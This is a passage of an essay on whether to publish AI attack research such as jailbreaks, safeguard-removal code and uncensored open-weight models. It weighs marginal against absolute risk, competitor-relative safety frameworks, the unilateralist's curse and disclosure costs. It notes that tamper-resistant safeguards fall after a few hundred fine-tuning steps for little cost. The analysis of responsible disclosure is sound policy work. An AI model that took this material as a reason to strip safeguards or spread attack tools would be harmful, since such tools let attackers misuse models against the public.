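European transport regulators prevent this kind of build-up with a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A release that added 5% to the risk would fail. But applying the principle means assuming that the existing level of risk is tolerable, which nobody has established for uncensored models.

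### When a rival sets the baseline

AI companies apply similar reasoning to their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones, but only if relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case, and promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards for this reason.

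The least careful company could set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 companies, marked Google DeepMind down for letting marginal risk relative to competitors justify releasing a model.

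Public weights may also not be equivalent to the model they're compared with. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for help with weapons. DeepSeek released R1's weights with few restrictions, and the model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. A company looking for a reason to relax its safeguards could have pointed to R1, but general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

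Williams and colleagues think relaxing the safeguards on one of two equally capable models leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the other, less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to a published jailbreak. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may never have heard of uncensored models, so a jailbreak that gets into the news gives that person something new, even if security researchers know of many alternatives.

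Williams and colleagues still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. If a rival's model is just as capable and easy to use, stricter safeguards may mostly inconvenience honest customers. But they object to letting competitors' behaviour define what is acceptable, particularly when companies can't see one another's safeguards well enough to compare them.

### When a stronger model arrives

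Suppose a researcher publishes code for removing safeguards when an uncensored version of the best open-weight model is already available. The code adds nothing that day. Six months later, a company releases the weights of a much stronger model, and the same code removes its refusals in an afternoon. The code's effect now depends on the abilities of a model the researcher could not have tested before publishing.

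Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to direct to be useful for disinformation, but research soon began to solve that problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek-R1 as a more recent example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak. It tells developers to repeat their tests after any material change. A developer can retest before its next release, but a researcher who finds that an old comparison no longer holds can't withdraw the published code.

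The comparison can go out of date even without a new model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people may improve an open-weight model after its release until it can do much more than the original safety tests showed.

The main reply is that attackers probably won't need the new code, because older methods will work on the stronger model too. Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to train models whose safeguards resist tampering. Developers often report that these safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best seem to last only several hundred steps. An attacker might still need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat safeguards that resisted thousands of steps. As long as safeguards are this easy to remove, a new removal method mainly offers convenience.

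This reply fails if a developer builds a defence that stops the older methods but not the new one. Publishing the code would then remove protection from every downloaded copy. Researchers can test for this before publishing by trying the new and existing methods on the most resistant models available. If only the new method works, the case for withholding the code is much stronger than if the new method is merely quicker.

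### The most optimistic researcher decides

Researchers also disagree about which releases are harmful, and it takes only one of them to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show what follows when several people can each take the same step and all of them want to do good. Each estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but individuals make mistakes in both directions. If the step is in fact harmful, it happens whenever at least one person is too optimistic:

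Chance that it happens = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who could release the attack, and p is the chance that any one of them mistakes a harmful release for a good one. Suppose the true value of the release is one unit below zero, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Then p is about 16%. The chance of a harmful release is 16% with one researcher, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. It rises because more people could make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

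This may have happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

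"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests three remedies. First, the people involved can share their reasons, although when a discovery is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share its details at all. Second, each person can assume that they are the most optimistic in the group and require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one worked example, someone acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 units with two people and to 1 with four. Third, everyone can defer to a group decision. Biologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

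Majority voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent, but AI security researchers may share a belief, learned from computer security, that publishing is good for defence. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act can leave out people who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous.

Deferring to the group can suppress good disclosures too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole idea. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They accept that deference makes things worse where people are already too reluctant to act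 alone, but suspect that modern scientists have little such reluctance because they are rewarded for being first.

In AI security, confidentiality agreements and fear of legal action already discourage researchers from publishing jailbreaks of hosted models, so further deference there could suppress useful warnings. People who upload uncensored models or tools for removing safeguards face no comparable restraint. Because a single upload makes the model or tool available to everyone, the unilateralist's curse seems a greater danger with these uploads.

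### What silence costs

Secrets of this kind often don't last. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 within months. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

Shevlane and Dafoe cite a legal scholar, Swire, who contrasted software with landmines. An army hides its landmines because outsiders can teach it little about them. Flaws in software are hard to hide, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. Jailbreaks are also hard to hide, but they can't always be fixed, and keeping one secret even briefly is useful if a company blocks the attack in the meantime.

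Withholding attacks also misleads people who decide whether to release a model's weights. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss included tests of tampering with the model, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist it. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a government official reading the other nine reports would learn nothing about how the models behave after modification, and so depends on outside researchers to publish what they find. If those researchers didn't publish attacks on tamper-resistant models, the main evidence about the defences would come from the people who built them.

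### Should some things stay private whatever else is public?

An absolute standard would be based on whether a release could help someone do serious harm, regardless of what else is available. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies this standard to weights and calls it irresponsible to release those of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only as far as they can show that this is safe. A similar rule for attack research would keep a working weapon protocol private even if an uncensored model could already produce one.

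A rule like this doesn't weaken as the baseline rises, and it doesn't let anyone use other people's carelessness as an excuse. *marginal risk is bs* compares marginal risk to a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would want that laboratory closed, even if many others were just as careless.

But an absolute standard, applied broadly, would forbid much useful defensive work. Almost any jailbreak could help somebody do harm, and so could a chemistry textbook or a tool for testing a company's network. Researchers also sometimes need models without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated how people behave online, including abusive posts that most hosted models would have refused to write.

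Absolute risk is also harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their causes. All 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could check. These are good reasons to judge most releases by the risk they add. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus for assessing open-weight models this way.

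An absolute rule against publishing works best for a short list of things a specialist can recognise, such as complete weapon protocols and models trained to produce them. Defenders rarely need their full details, and wrongly judging that they give attackers nothing new could lead to many deaths. For ordinary jailbreaks and software exploits, the same rule would block far more defensive work and prevent much less harm.

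### Findings and ready-made tools

These objections apply more to some releases than to others. If every researcher published attack success rates, developers and regulators would know which safeguards fail, and attackers would gain little. If every researcher also published a tool that runs the attack with one command, attackers would have a constantly updated supply of tools. For the field as a whole, there is therefore a good case for publishing findings, but the case for publishing tools depends on whether defenders need public access or could get the tools privately.

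The moving baseline matters mainly for tools, prompts and modified weights, because attackers accumulate these. The objection about stronger models also applies mainly to them. Code that works on this year's model may work on next year's too, but a success rate measured on this year's model gives attackers no help with the next one.

The unilateralist's curse can also apply to a finding published without the method. When war broke out, Rotblat had no design for a bomb, but he set off Britain's atomic bomb project by telling colleagues what he had realised. Similarly, attackers who hear that someone has found a universal jailbreak for a hosted model might decide that it is worth looking for one, which is a reason to wait for the fix before announcing the finding. There is much less reason to wait with downloaded weights, since attackers already know that they can remove the safeguards.

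Descriptions of methods fall between findings and tools. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in 2020 that a paper without code often leads others to do the work of making its method easy to use. Language models can now do some of that work, so the objections to releasing tools increasingly apply to detailed descriptions too.
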